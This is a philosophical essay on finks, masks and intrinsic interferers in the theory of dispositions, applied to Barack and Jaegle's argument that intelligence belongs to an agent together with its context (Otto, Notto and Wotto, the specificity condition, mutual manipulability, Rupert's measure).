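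Barack and Jaegle make a better point in the same passage: a system can fink only if it changes, either because someone adds or removes a part or because the system gains or loses a causal power. This suggests a more modest premise, that a system with a disposition would respond to the stimulus *if nothing outside the system interfered*. Handfield proposes a similar clause in *Unfinkable dispositions*, where he calls conditions ideal for an object when there are no finks or antidotes outside it and the actual laws of nature hold. He admits that this is hardly an analysis of dispositions, because we have little idea what finks and antidotes are except that they make the conditional false. Even so, with such a clause the safety switch is no longer a counterexample, because it is outside the wire.

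The proof is valid with the modest premise, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks an object can contain its own fink. They will say that the clause should also exclude interference from inside the system. The premise assumes that internal interference differs from external interference, which is the point in dispute.

Barack and Jaegle's reply to another objection creates a further difficulty. The objection is that no single conditional is true of a system in every possible world where it has a given disposition. They reply that they only need *some* true pairing of stimulus and response in each of those worlds. Similarly, someone who lives in a city must have some neighbour, although no particular person has to be that neighbour. But step 5 of the proof is about one particular pair, C and R. If having D only guarantees some response to some stimulus, S could fail to respond to C with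 R and still have D.

### What the third condition adds

In the autofink test, one supposes that a candidate has the disposition, stimulates it, and sees whether it responds. The candidate fails if it doesn't respond and nothing outside it explains why. This amounts to checking whether the candidate responds when stimulated, which is how the removal test ruled out all six proper subsystems of the lamp.

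The test is still a useful reminder that when a candidate fails, another system may have the disposition. That system can be larger than the candidate, as when the wire is added to the battery and socket, or smaller, as when the soldered strip is left out of the lamp. People who only remove parts will find the smaller system but may not think to look for a larger one.

The requirement that a change could stop the disposition from showing is much too easy to meet. A hammer can stop any lamp from lighting a bulb, so the lamp with a pebble taped to it meets the requirement as easily as the ordinary lamp does. Barack and Jaegle themselves remark that even fairly simple systems are open to many finks.

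We could more strictly require that the change be a true fink or mask, so that the system has the disposition until the stimulus arrives. But this would exclude some real dispositions. In *Unfinkable dispositions*, Handfield can't find a fink or an antidote for vulnerability, because whatever would protect a person from attack seems to make them no longer vulnerable. He also considers the possibility that the most basic physical properties are dispositions that depend on the state of the entire world. Any interference would then change what the disposition depends on, so nothing could count as a fink. Since Barack and Jaegle describe a fink as a further system outside the first, a disposition that belonged to the whole universe would fail their condition too.

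It would be better to drop this requirement. The rest of the third condition is that a system can't block its own disposition. This part is more interesting, and philosophers had been arguing about it for years before Barack and Jaegle gave their proof.

### The case against intrinsic finks

Sungho Choi raised the issue in 2005 while trying to distinguish dispositions from *categorical* properties such as shape. His "trickily triangular" object, which Handfield discusses in *Unfinkable dispositions*, is triangular but turns rectangular very quickly when someone counts its corners. Something inside the object therefore makes the conditional "if someone counted its corners, they would get three" false, even though the object is triangular before the count. Choi and Handfield think an object can't have a disposition if something inside it makes the matching conditional false in this way.

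Handfield's main example varies Lewis's sorcerer case. The sorcerer enchants the glass in advance, so that the glass itself will turn rubbery when struck, rather than waiting for something to strike it. Its microstructure is like that of any other glass, but Handfield doubts that it is fragile. He finds it obvious that a soldier is no longer vulnerable once a sorcerer has enchanted him to grow scales before any blow can land.

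Choi suggests that we use two tests when we decide whether an object has a disposition:

- *The conditional test*: would the object respond if it underwent the stimulus?
- *The nomic duplicate test*: is it clear enough that some possible duplicate of the object, under the same laws of nature, has the disposition?

Lewis's original glass, with the sorcerer standing by, fails the conditional test but passes the duplicate test, because a duplicate without a sorcerer is fragile. The enchanted glass fails both tests, because it wouldn't break if struck and every duplicate of it has the same enchantment.

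Randolph Clarke has objected that these tests conflict when something outside an object disables its internal fink. Suppose a second sorcerer stands beside a duplicate of the enchanted glass, ready to cancel the enchantment if anything strikes the duplicate. The duplicate would break if struck, so it passes the conditional test. If that makes it fragile, the original enchanted glass has a fragile duplicate and passes the duplicate test after all. Choi could reply that the second sorcerer is a reverse fink, who makes the duplicate fragile only when it is struck. That reply is reasonable, but someone who already thinks the enchanted glass is fragile need not accept it.

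Handfield gives a more general explanation, which also covers extrinsic dispositions. On his view, when we call something fragile, we mean roughly that, under ideal conditions, being in its *whole* intrinsic state would cause it to break when struck. The enchantment is part of the glass's intrinsic state, so adding it changes the basis of the disposition. The trickily triangular object is different because its shape depends only on its geometry, not on the strange substance it is made of.

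Handfield tests this view on an object with a built-in jet engine that starts whenever someone weighs it. Many people would say that the engine makes the scale give a false reading but leaves the object's weight unchanged, which would make the engine an intrinsic fink. Handfield replies that weight in this sense must be categorical. If we instead define weight as a disposition to press down on a scale, the engine does change it. This reply is consistent, but it makes the principle very hard to refute, because whenever someone finds a property that seems to survive an intrinsic fink, Handfield can conclude that it wasn't a disposition.

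*Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, by Handfield and Bird, gives the example that bears most directly on parts and wholes. A uranium pile above its critical mass is disposed to melt down. Boron rods hang above it, and a fail-safe mechanism drops them into the pile if the radiation gets too high. The uranium itself keeps its disposition to melt down throughout. The uranium and the raised rods together are also disposed to melt down, but only finkishly, because the mechanism outside them would lower the rods. The uranium, the rods and the mechanism together have no such disposition, as long as the mechanism works.

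Handfield and Bird extend this conclusion to masks. Joon can't digest lactose, the sugar in milk, because his body doesn't make the enzyme lactase. If he mixes lactase into a milky drink, he avoids the usual discomfort but is still lactose intolerant. Jim's body makes its own lactase, which breaks down lactose in the same way, but nobody would say that Jim is lactose intolerant but has an internal antidote.

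Michael Fara allows an exception for temporary masks. Someone who gets a stomach-ache from lemons may avoid it by drinking milk first. Fara says this person is still disposed to get a stomach-ache, but would lose the disposition after an operation that permanently improved their digestion. Handfield and Bird aren't sure that milk lining someone's stomach is intrinsic to that person, any more than the occupant of an office is an intrinsic feature of the office. But they are willing to grant the exception, because it doesn't affect interferers that are both internal and lasting.

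### Clarke's examples and Choi's reply

Clarke's best-known example of an intrinsic fink is a strong man who acquires a property that saps his strength whenever he touches a heavy object. Until he touches one, his muscles are the same as those of other strong people, which seems a good reason to call him strong. Also, if a device outside him drained his strength at a touch, he would still be strong until he touched a heavy object, and it is hard to see why moving the device inside him should make a difference.

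Choi answered in 2012 that the same reasoning gives absurd results in everyday cases. Aluminium has the kind of microstructure that makes other metals rust, but only the layer of oxide that forms on its surface protects it. A bird weighs as much as many things that fall when dropped, but only its ability to fly keeps it up. One could describe a rectangular brick as a sphere with outer parts that stop it from rolling. If the strong man is still strong, aluminium would seem to be disposed to rust, the bird to fall and the brick to roll downhill.

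Kittle (2015), in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, tries to separate the plausible cases from the absurd ones. He argues that to specify a disposition fully, we must give the circumstances as well as the stimulus and response. When a metallurgist calls some metal rods disposed to break when dropped, she may mean at 10 to 20 degrees above absolute zero. In her kitchen, she would call the same rods not disposed to break, without contradicting herself. A healthy bird is disposed to fall in a vacuum, or at a height of 10 to 20 kilometres. But it sounds absurd to say that it is disposed to fall in the same circumstances in which it is disposed to fly.

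Something can even have conflicting dispositions in the same circumstances if the dispositions are weak enough. Suppose a bird counts as disposed to fly only if it would fly in at least 90% of the relevant cases. It can also be disposed to fall, but only if falling in 10% of those cases is enough to count.

Kittle applies this to a story Clarke tells about a childhood game of American football. Clarke broke free of the defenders and ran for the goal, but dropped the ball on the way. He says that he had the power to score and that his own tendency to drop the ball masked it. If someone who scores on 30% of such runs counts as able to score, and someone who drops the ball on 20% counts as disposed to drop it, the same boy can easily have both the ability and the disposition.

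In *Against Intrinsic Interferers* (2017), Choi denies that this draws the distinction Clarke needs and says no such distinction is in sight. According to Turyn's *On dispositional masks*, Choi prefers to say that the boy has a probabilistic disposition to score. A fair coin that lands on tails has a disposition to land on heads half the time, and nothing has masked it. Turyn agrees about the football but thinks drunkenness is a better example of an intrinsic interferer, because it is an internal state that interferes with what a person can do.

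Either way, the football story doesn't count against Barack and Jaegle's view. They require only that a system show its disposition under some conditions, and a boy who scores on 30% of his runs does. The strong man is a more serious problem because his strength disappears whenever he tries to use it.

### Tugby's robot

In *On the Reality of Intrinsically Finkable Dispositions*, Tugby (2016) largely accepts Choi's criticism of Clarke but offers a new argument for intrinsic finks. He imagines a robot, Batfink, that carries enough charge to kill any living thing that touches it, provided its battery stays connected. Whenever a living thing touches it, a part called the charge modulator disconnects the battery. The robot is therefore safe to touch, but Tugby thinks it is disposed to electrocute.

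One reason, which Tugby takes from Ashwell, is that the modulator, which prevents electrocution, would seem redundant if the robot weren't disposed to electrocute anyone. Tugby recognises that opponents can easily reply that the robot needs the modulator because it would *gain* the disposition without it.

Tugby then asks where the new disposition would come from. Suppose the modulator detaches and nothing else in the robot changes. The only property the robot gains is the negative one of lacking a modulator, or perhaps the property of having a certain internal structure *and nothing more*, which Armstrong calls a totality. Tugby argues that an absence can't give a thing a disposition, because dispositions rest on concrete features that have causal effects. The totality can't either, since only the "nothing more" is new and its positive content was there before. He concludes that the robot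 had the disposition all along because of its battery.

This is a good argument that *something* was disposed to electrocute people all along, but it doesn't show that the whole robot was. Suppose two equally strong springs hold a gate half open by pulling it in opposite directions. If someone unhooks one, the gate swings towards the other, though neither the gate nor the remaining spring has gained a positive property. We needn't conclude that the gate was disposed to swing while both springs held it, because the remaining spring was disposed to pull on it all along and the other spring balanced the pull. In the same way, the rest of the robot was dangerous all along, and the modulator protected people from it.

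Tugby generalises from the robot to two conditions, which he takes to be jointly sufficient for an intrinsically finkable disposition:

1. The object has a part that we would ordinarily think confers the disposition.
2. Someone could physically remove the alleged fink without making any other positive change to the object.

He uses the same conditions for masks, and they give these results for the robot and for Choi's cases:

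| Object and disposition | Part that confers it | Removal without other positive changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, to electrocute | The battery | Possible, by detaching the modulator | Has the disposition |
| Flying bird, to fall | The heavy body | Possible, by removing the wings | Has the disposition |
| Aluminium, to rust | Its metallic microstructure, on Choi's account | Impossible | Conditions not met |
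| Brick, to roll | None | Possible, with a chisel | Conditions not met |

Tugby accepts the result that the bird is disposed to fall. He finds this natural to say because the bird has to work constantly to stay in the air. Much of this disagreement with Choi may come from leaving the stimulus vague. A bird that stops flapping will eventually come down, but a healthy bird released from a height will usually fly away.

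Tugby argues that nothing could lose the protective behaviour and still be aluminium. One can make an alloy that corrodes more easily, but an alloy has new positive properties. His conclusion seems right even though one can scrape the oxide off, because the fresh surface forms a new layer as soon as air reaches it. The example works better if we ask whether aluminium is disposed to corrode right through, rather than to rust, since rust is iron oxide and aluminium contains no iron.

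The brick is a harder case. Fara says that a brick isn't disposed to roll, because its corners are permanent. But Choi imagines a brick that regularly changes into a sphere and back. It still isn't disposed to roll while it is rectangular, though that shape is temporary. Tugby answers that an ordinary brick has no spherical part. We can imagine a sphere inside it, but we could just as well imagine a star or a dog.

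But suppose a manufacturer puts a steel ball inside each brick. The brick now has a spherical part in the everyday sense, and the ball is disposed to roll. Someone could chip away the surrounding clay without making any positive change to the ball. Both conditions are met, so the brick should be disposed to roll, which is as absurd as before. Tugby could insist that the ball doesn't confer this disposition on the brick, but he would then have to explain why the battery confers its disposition on the robot.

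### What each side implies for parts and wholes

Handfield and Bird can say that the ball is disposed to roll and the brick isn't, and that the robot without its modulator is disposed to electrocute while the complete robot isn't. This fits the parity argument better than it first appears. A fink can go from being outside an object to being inside it without any physical change, but we are then talking about a different object.

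Tugby points out that their approach can produce an odd asymmetry. Jim's lactase is outside the milk he drinks, so the milk can still be disposed to poison him, with the lactase as an antidote. But Jim isn't disposed to be poisoned by the milk, because the lactase belongs to him. One can avoid the asymmetry by saying that milk is disposed to poison only people who lack lactase. Otherwise one has to accept that one of two things can be disposed to take part in an interaction when the other isn't, as Lewis did for his disc and its observer.

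Interferers that work in reverse give some support to Handfield and Bird. Choi (2019), in *Reverse‐Cycle Intrinsic Finks*, notes that philosophers have paid little attention to reverse finks inside an object. Consider a lamp with a spring that connects its battery only when someone screws in a bulb. The lamp lights every bulb screwed into it, and we would naturally say that it can light bulbs while it is still in its box. If the spring were an internal reverse fink, the lamp wouldn't be disposed to light bulbs until someone screwed in a bulb. The spring is instead part of how the lamp works. By the same standard, if the spring *disconnected* the battery whenever someone screwed in a bulb, the lamp wouldn't be disposed to light bulbs.

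The choice between these views affects how to interpret the removal test. On Tugby's conditions, the lamp with the soldered strip is disposed to light bulbs, because it contains a working lamp and someone could take the strip off. No addition of this kind could take the disposition away, so having the disposition would be closer to monotone, although lighting bulbs would not be. Anyone using the removal test would have to distinguish having the disposition from lighting bulbs, since the test shows only whether bulbs light. On Handfield and Bird's view, the strip takes the disposition away from the whole, so a dark bulb is good evidence about whether the lamp as it stands has the disposition.

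The two sides still agree about minimal bearers in all these cases. If the complete robot has the disposition to electrocute, it isn't a minimal bearer, because the robot without its modulator has the disposition too. If the complete robot lacks the disposition, it isn't a bearer at all. Either way, we find the minimal bearer by removing the modulator, and Barack and Jaegle's first two conditions are enough to identify it. Anyone handling the robot should know that it is safe as built but will become deadly if someone removes the modulator.

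The dispute matters more when nobody can separate the interferer from the rest. The enchantment isn't a piece of the glass, and the property that saps the strong man's strength may belong to the same muscles that make him strong. Refusal training in an AI model may be similar, since it alters the model itself. If such a man is strong, he might be a minimal bearer of a disposition that he never shows, and the third condition rules that out. Tugby's conditions are only sufficient and may not be met here, so they don't settle the matter.

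Sometimes the part that limits a disposition also makes it possible. Handfield and Bird discuss a pocket calculator with a ten-digit display and an equally limited memory. Long addition requires memory, because digits have to be carried from one column to the next. Without the memory, the processor may be able to add only one digit at a time. This is a reason to doubt that the processor itself can add any two numbers and is only held back by the display and the memory.

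Handfield and Bird also ask why we should attribute the calculator's disposition to the processor alone rather than to the processor and memory together. They call this the *privileging problem* and think it may have an answer, though they don't offer one. The problem is easier if we first specify the task. If the task is to add numbers of a few digits, the processor needs the memory, so a minimal bearer must include both. If the task is to add numbers however long they are, neither the calculator nor any part of it can do it.

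## Separating parts of the system from background conditions

The removal test identifies what a disposition needs in order to show, but some of those things are parts of the bearer and others are background conditions. A lamp goes dark if someone removes its battery, which is part of the lamp. Likewise, a plant is disposed to produce oxygen but stops doing so if someone removes the carbon dioxide from the air, even though that carbon dioxide isn't part of the plant.

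A lamp also needs moderate warmth, because a very cold battery delivers almost no current. If warmth had been on the list of the lamp's parts, it would have looked as necessary as the wire.

Barack and Jaegle raise the plant as an objection to their own argument and call the problem "profound". In their terms, the *grounds* of a disposition are whatever allows an agent to perform the task. Grounds are internal if they are parts of the system that has the disposition, and external if they aren't, like the plant's carbon dioxide. They concede that their autofink test can't distinguish internal from external grounds. Applying the test once can only reject a candidate that lacks something necessary, and applying it repeatedly leads to a system that contains everything necessary, including external grounds. They conclude that the test is necessary but not sufficient for identifying the right system.

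The distinction between parts and background conditions matters for the thesis of extended intelligence, according to which intelligence belongs to an agent and its context together. The context may include physical surroundings, other agents, tools and language. A critic can say that people need these things only as background conditions, as plants need carbon dioxide.

### Otto, Notto and Wotto

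Barack and Jaegle base their argument on a comparison of three men with Alzheimer's disease. Otto wants to walk from his Manhattan hotel to the Metropolitan Museum of Art. He has nothing to help him remember the way, so he turns at random while avoiding the traffic and the East River. Because the streets form a regular grid, he eventually arrives. Notto is also in Manhattan but keeps a notebook of directions, so he succeeds more often. Wotto has lost his phone on a hike in the woods. He has no streets to follow and can't find his way back to his car.

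The names are easy to confuse. The original Otto, from Clark and Chalmers's *The extended mind* (1998), carries a notebook, so he corresponds to Barack and Jaegle's Notto. Barack and Jaegle mix up the names themselves when they call "Otto with the notebook" more intelligent than "Notto without", since Notto has the notebook in their story.

They argue that the notebook is part of the system that navigates, because without it Notto would walk just like Otto. But they set the threshold low enough for Otto to count as navigating, so Notto would still count as navigating if he lost his notebook. The notebook is necessary only for a more demanding disposition, such as reaching the museum within an hour.

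Barack and Jaegle also argue that the streets are part of the system, because Otto can navigate and Wotto can't, though neither has any aids. The table shows what would happen if each man were in the other place. Barack and Jaegle describe Otto and Notto in Manhattan and Wotto in the woods, and the table's other results follow from what they say about the men.

| Walker | Aids | In Manhattan | In the woods |
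|---|---|---|---|
| Otto | None | Arrives slowly | Wanders at random |
| Notto | Notebook about Manhattan | Arrives more reliably | Wanders at random |
| Wotto | None, having lost his phone | Arrives slowly | Wanders at random |

Otto and Wotto would do equally well in either place, so the streets, rather than anything about the two men, explain why one succeeds and the other fails. Carbon dioxide likewise affects how much oxygen a plant gives off. Barack and Jaegle infer that the bearer of intelligence extends beyond the agent, because the same agent performs differently in different contexts and different agents perform differently in the same context. The same reasoning would imply that a plant extends into the air, since the same plant gives off more oxygen in some air than in other air, and two plants in the same air may give off different amounts.

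### Whether every agent alone is an autofink

Barack and Jaegle also have a more formal argument, based on their claim that no system can block its own disposition. They say that "every agent alone is an autofink", because agents generally can't perform tasks without various parts of their context. They conclude that the disposition belongs to a larger system, the agent in its context.

But needing a context doesn't make an agent an autofink. The woods' lack of streets is a fact about the woods, so if it stops Wotto from navigating, Wotto isn't blocking himself. Barack and Jaegle count their coffee drinker's lack of oxygen as a fink and say he is still disposed to stay awake. By the same reasoning, the lack of streets would be a fink, and Wotto would still be disposed to navigate. To treat the two men differently, Barack and Jaegle would need a way to tell external grounds from internal ones,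 which the autofink test doesn't provide.

Barack and Jaegle's claims about Otto also seem to conflict. They first say that he "does not autofink", because he would navigate if someone placed him in Manhattan, but later say that "Otto without Manhattan autofinks". They say elsewhere that they use "Otto" as shorthand for Otto together with Manhattan, but that reading doesn't fit the first claim, because a system that already includes Manhattan can't be placed there.

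A better explanation is that they have changed the stimulus. In the first verdict, being placed in Manhattan is the stimulus, and Otto passes. In the second, Manhattan is on the list of parts, and Otto fails without it. Both verdicts can be correct because they are about different dispositions. Otto is disposed to find the museum when placed in Manhattan, but not to find his way wherever he is. The same is true of Wotto, whom Barack and Jaegle test only in the woods.

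They consider a compromise on which the bearer is sometimes the agent and sometimes the agent in context, depending on what people are talking about. They have some sympathy for this but reply that Otto relies on the streets even when he has no notebook, and that beavers can't do what beavers do without dams. But a beaver at an undammed stream will often build a dam, which suggests the disposition is the beaver's own.

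### The specificity condition

To separate internal from external grounds, Barack and Jaegle add what they call the *specificity condition*. For a given agent and type of task, something is an internal ground if:

1. it is part of the minimal system that passes the autofink test, and
2. it is not present across types of task.

Otto needs oxygen to find the museum, but he also needs it to play tennis or solve a maths problem, so oxygen is a background condition. He needs the street grid to find the museum but not for tennis or maths, so the grid is part of the system that navigates. "Present" has to mean something like "needed", since the streets still surround Otto while he does maths in his hotel. Barack and Jaegle claim only that the two requirements together work for a range of central cases, not that they are necessary or sufficient in every case.

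Counting something as part of a system if it is specific to some of the things the whole does fails to rule out background conditions in a plant. In air without carbon dioxide, a plant stops giving off oxygen, but for a while it can still bend towards the light and draw up water. Carbon dioxide is therefore specific to some of the things the plant does, so this condition would make it part of the system that produces oxygen, which is the mistake the condition was meant to prevent.

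The condition also has trouble with general-purpose parts. Suppose a household has one battery, which it moves between a lamp, a doorbell and a radio. All three need the battery, so it would count as background. The lamp's wire and socket would then be the only internal grounds for its disposition to light bulbs. If the household threw away the doorbell and the radio, the battery would count as part of the lamp again, although nobody had touched the lamp.

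Barack and Jaegle could not solve this problem by applying the condition only to agents, because people have general-purpose parts too. Working memory, which keeps a few items in mind for a short time, helps someone to follow directions, add up a bill and hold a conversation. If having many uses makes working memory a background condition, then injuring it, like a shortage of oxygen, leaves the person's intelligence unchanged. Similarly, Notto's notebook would stop being part of the system if he began to use it for shopping, cooking and maths as well as for finding his way, even though he would then depend on it most.

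Things needed for only one task cause the opposite problem. Otto can't walk to the Metropolitan Museum unless it exists, but he can play tennis without it, so the museum would be part of the system that walks there. Putting the museum in the description of the response avoids this, but one can then equally put Manhattan in the description of the stimulus, and the grid is no longer a part either.

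It is also unclear how many types of task "across types of task" requires. People need light to read, play tennis and find a museum, but not to hum a tune. If only things needed for every type of task are background, light is part of the system that reads. Counting things needed for many types of task as background would require a threshold for "many".

### Exempting the agent

Otto is present in every task he performs, so the specificity condition would make him part of the background too. Barack and Jaegle reply that "for better or worse," they "presuppose the agent," because their question was which parts of an agent's context belong to the system.

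This is fair if we have already agreed that some of the context belongs to the system. But their opponent thinks none of it does, and the specificity condition is no argument against that view. It gives a reason to leave oxygen out, but it doesn't explain why something needed for only one type of task should be part of the bearer.

The exemption could apply to working memory if working memory is part of the agent. Barack and Jaegle minimally define an agent as a policy, which maps states and rewards to actions, plus the apparatus that makes the decisions. Whether working memory belongs to this apparatus is open to dispute, and they say they are willing to expand the definition. So we can't use the condition to determine whether working memory is part of the system until we have drawn the agent's boundary by other means.

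One of Barack and Jaegle's own examples suggests that we shouldn't always presuppose that the agent is part of the bearer. George, who lives in the year 3000, pushes buttons in a system that manufactures tool parts. The system is less efficient when he is inattentive, but it still makes the parts. With the low threshold that Barack and Jaegle favour, the system has the disposition to make tool parts without George, so the minimal bearer excludes him. Yet they credit George with the tool parts when they compare him with Fred, a Stone Age toolmaker.

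### A notebook, a pencil and a nerve

Clark and Chalmers were mainly asking what a person believes. In their example, Otto hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is healthy, remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook plays the same role for Otto as memory does for Inga, so he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up. If his notebook had said 51st Street, he would have walked there instead, even if everything inside his skin had been the same.

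Before discussing beliefs, they defend a more general claim about people and tools that interact. If we take away the tool, they say, the system becomes less competent, just as it would if we removed part of a brain. This is true, but it is also true of oxygen. When they turn to the notebook, they rely on four features that are more selective:

1. Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
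2. He can get at the information in it without difficulty.
3. He automatically accepts what it says.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, and it is there because he did.

Clark and Chalmers regard the fourth feature, that Otto consciously endorsed the information in the past, as arguable, since someone might acquire a belief without ever noticing it. The notebook needn't be available at every moment. Inga keeps her beliefs while she sleeps, so Otto can keep his while he showers without the notebook.

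Oxygen fails these conditions because it contains no information for Otto to look up. The street grid limits where he can turn, but he doesn't consult it and has never stored information in it. Kirchhoff says in *Extended cognition and constitution* that arguments from similar function either risk "cognitive bloat", where too much counts as cognitive, or cannot settle how finely to describe the functions.

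*Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, a chapter by Adams and Aizawa, opens with a sharper objection. They ask why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and have Clark answer that "it was coupled to the mathematician." They call this the *coupling-constitution fallacy*, which is inferring that something is part of an agent's cognitive apparatus because it interacts with the agent in the right way. A nerve, for example, makes a muscle contract but isn't part of the muscle.

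The pencil is a less damaging example than the nerve. A single brain cell doesn't think that 2 + 2 = 4 either, but it may be part of a brain that does. The joke leaves open whether the mathematician and the pencil together form a system that does sums, which is the question at issue. The nerve example does show that causal interaction isn't enough to make one thing part of another. This is another form of the problem of external grounds, and it applies to Barack and Jaegle's argument from changes in performance.

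Adams and Aizawa think we need a "mark of the cognitive", something that distinguishes cognitive processes from all others. They propose that cognitive states must involve *non-derived content*, which is content that doesn't come from social convention. A stop sign means "stop" because people have agreed that it does, whereas a thought about a tree is about a tree without any such agreement. The words in a notebook also get their meaning from convention, so on this view looking something up in a notebook isn't itself a cognitive process.

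Clark replies that people can imagine the overlapping circles of a Venn diagram, and that the meaning of the overlap is a convention. Adams and Aizawa answer that the convention gives the circles on paper their meaning, but something else may make a mental image represent those circles. They admit that psychology has no well-established theory of what cognition is.

They also argue that the brain processes information differently from common devices. As evidence, they say that brains can handle language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive cars, while devices such as mobile phones and personal computers can't. This evidence is weaker now that machines can do these things, although they may do them differently from brains.

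Even if Adams and Aizawa are right about cognition, their proposal doesn't identify what has a disposition to walk to a museum. Otto's legs contain no representations, but they are surely part of what gets him there.

### Changing the part and changing the whole

Scientists who explain how a mechanism works face a similar problem, because not everything inside a mechanism is a working part of it. Klein (2018), in *Mechanisms, resources, and background conditions*, imagines a wombat that crawls into a car's engine compartment and falls asleep. The wombat interacts with the engine but isn't a component of it.

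Klein discusses a criterion that Carl Craver proposed in 2007, called *mutual manipulability*. Suppose that S is a whole that does something and x is one of its parts. What x does is a component of what S does if:

- some intervention on what x does would change what S does, and
- some intervention on what S does would change what x does.

A car's fuel injectors pass the test for being part of the system, because changing their speed changes how the engine runs, and speeding up the engine changes what the injectors do. Lubricant fails the test because pressing the accelerator doesn't affect whether the lubricant is there. Gravity also fails, because running the engine doesn't change it.

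*A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* reports Baumgartner and Casini's objection that an ideal intervention would change one thing independently of the other, which nobody can do when one is part of the other. *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, by Craver, Glennan and Povich, returns to the criterion in response to such critics. The rough version of the criterion is enough for Otto's case.

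Klein is more concerned with fuel. Petrol passes the criterion because an engine stops without it and uses it up by running. Glycogen, a store of energy in the brain, also passes, because forming long-term memories uses it up and depleting it causes amnesia. Klein therefore distinguishes two kinds of component. A *mechanical part*, such as a fuel injector, stays in place and has a particular job. A *resource*, such as petrol, is usually consumed or tied up, comes in interchangeable amounts and can serve many processes at once, so people easily mistake it for a background condition. Klein counts working memory as a resource, so something can be useful for many tasks and still be a component.

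Carbon dioxide also passes the test. A plant produces less oxygen when it has less carbon dioxide, and if we increase its oxygen production by giving it more light, it uses more carbon dioxide. So carbon dioxide is a component of the *mechanism* that produces oxygen, although it isn't part of the plant. A mechanism can therefore include things that the bearer takes in from outside.

Craver's criterion applies only to things already inside some whole. To use it on Otto or Notto, we have to draw a wide boundary, perhaps around all of Manhattan, and ask which things inside it are components of the walk.

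The notebook passes the test, because changing an entry makes Notto take a wrong turning, and sending him to the museum makes him open the notebook. The street grid fails it, because closing a street would change Otto's route, but his walking doesn't change the streets. The oxygen in his blood is a resource like petrol, since he slows down without enough of it and uses more when he walks faster. The oxygen in the street is closer to a background condition, because his walking has almost no effect on it.

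### Rupert's count of working partners

A different approach is to look at which things regularly work together. Rupert (2019), in *What Is a Cognitive System?*, tries to identify a person's whole cognitive system, which he compares to the self. He thinks people are intelligent because they are flexible, and flexible because many mechanisms can combine in different ways for different tasks. On this view, contributing to many types of task is a reason to count something as part of the system, which is the reverse of the specificity condition.

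His measure is the *conditional probability of co-contribution*, the probability that some mechanisms contribute to a kind of behaviour given that others do. Suppose Otto uses his eyes on 90 of 100 walks and also uses a walking stick on 30 of those 90. The probability that his eyes contribute given that the stick does is 30/30 = 1. The probability that the stick contributes given that his eyes do is 30/90, or one-third.

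Rupert's procedure takes every set of two or more mechanisms, splits it into two groups in every possible way, and finds the probability of each group contributing given the other. For *n* mechanisms, this gives

*3ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1*

probabilities for each kind of behaviour. Rupert works through an example with four mechanisms, which gives 50. Ten would give 57,002. He then ranks the probabilities, looks for a natural gap between high and low ones, and counts how often each mechanism appears above the gap. He expects a second gap in these counts. The mechanisms above it make up the cognitive system.

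The mechanisms needn't affect one another. Two parts of a brain may contribute to the same behaviour without interacting, just as two people may regularly give to the same charity without meeting. Rupert uses this point to answer Clark, who worried that the measure would break up a mind made of isolated modules.

Felipe de Brigard has objected that a measure based on past use might include mechanisms that no longer do anything, because some tasks shift from the back of the brain towards the front as people age. Rupert responds by considering what each mechanism would contribute in other realistic life histories. This brings the measure closer to what the mechanisms are disposed to do.

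Oxygen contributes to every piece of intelligent behaviour, so the probability that it contributes is 1 given that any other mechanism does. Rupert still excludes it from the system because it also contributes to everything else in the body, such as digestion, and so makes no *distinctive* contribution to intelligence. Light is harder to exclude because it contributes specifically to vision. Rupert says that the system consists of lasting mechanisms that contribute repeatedly, whereas each bit of light interacts with a person only briefly.

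A tool used for a single task scores badly because it never appears in the lists for other tasks. This would rule out the street grid, and also Notto's notebook if he uses it only to find his way. But Rupert allows that a tool someone uses constantly for many purposes, perhaps an iPhone, might belong to that person's cognitive system. The original Otto uses his notebook in all sorts of situations, so it is also a good candidate.

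Rupert's measure is meant only for subjects that have shown a reasonably wide range of intelligent behaviour. Otherwise, he says, "all bets are off", so the measure doesn't apply to a lamp, which does only one job. A notebook could fall outside Notto's lasting cognitive system and still be part of whatever gets him to the museum on time.

### Oxygen, the street grid and the notebook

| Test | Oxygen | Street grid | Notebook |
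|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Necessary | Necessary | Necessary only for a more demanding task, such as arriving within an hour |
| Specificity condition | Background | Part | Part if necessary and used for few types of task, otherwise background |
| Clark and Chalmers's conditions | Not part | Not part | Part |
| Adams and Aizawa's non-derived content | Not cognitive | Not cognitive | Not cognitive |
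| Mutual manipulability | A resource in the blood, but background in the street | Background | Part |
| Rupert's measure | Background | Not part | Part only if used for many types of task |

Only the removal test and the specificity condition favour including the street grid, and the removal test can't separate parts from background conditions. This is a problem for Barack and Jaegle, because the grid is supposed to make Otto-in-Manhattan the bearer of the disposition. There is more support for including the notebook, but the specificity condition and Rupert's measure conflict on whether using it more widely makes it more or less a part of the system.

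Some of these disagreements arise because the criteria are about different things. Clark and Chalmers's four conditions are about beliefs, Adams and Aizawa's criterion is about cognitive processes, Craver's is about mechanisms, and Rupert's is about something like a self. Klein adds that how we categorize something can depend on what we want to explain. For example, engine oil is background over a few days, but over longer periods it behaves like a resource because it degrades with use.

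For dispositions, the best approach is to include whatever we hold fixed in the stimulus. If we are comparing people, we can ask how each would manage in Manhattan, and Otto and Wotto then have the same disposition. A city planner comparing places could instead hold the people fixed and say that Manhattan, unlike the woods, is disposed to let people with poor memories reach their destinations. If both the person and the place may vary, we can attribute a disposition to the pair.

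Barack and Jaegle would not be satisfied with this, because they say their claim is about metaphysics, not language or method. But they are also "sanguine" about the view that agents *are* what they call agents-in-context. If that view is right, their disagreement with people who attribute intelligence to agents may be mostly about what to call an agent.

### What follows if context is part of the bearer

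Barack and Jaegle conclude from their thesis that intelligence is bound to a context, particular to tasks, and *incommensurable*, meaning that any measure of it is relative to an agent and a context. Fred the toolmaker would do badly on a modern aptitude test, and George would do badly on a test of the skills Fred needed. They infer that artificial general intelligence is impossible in the strict sense, since no disposition to perform tasks in general exists. Elsewhere they say, more cautiously, that the idea is incoherent unless "general" is qualified.

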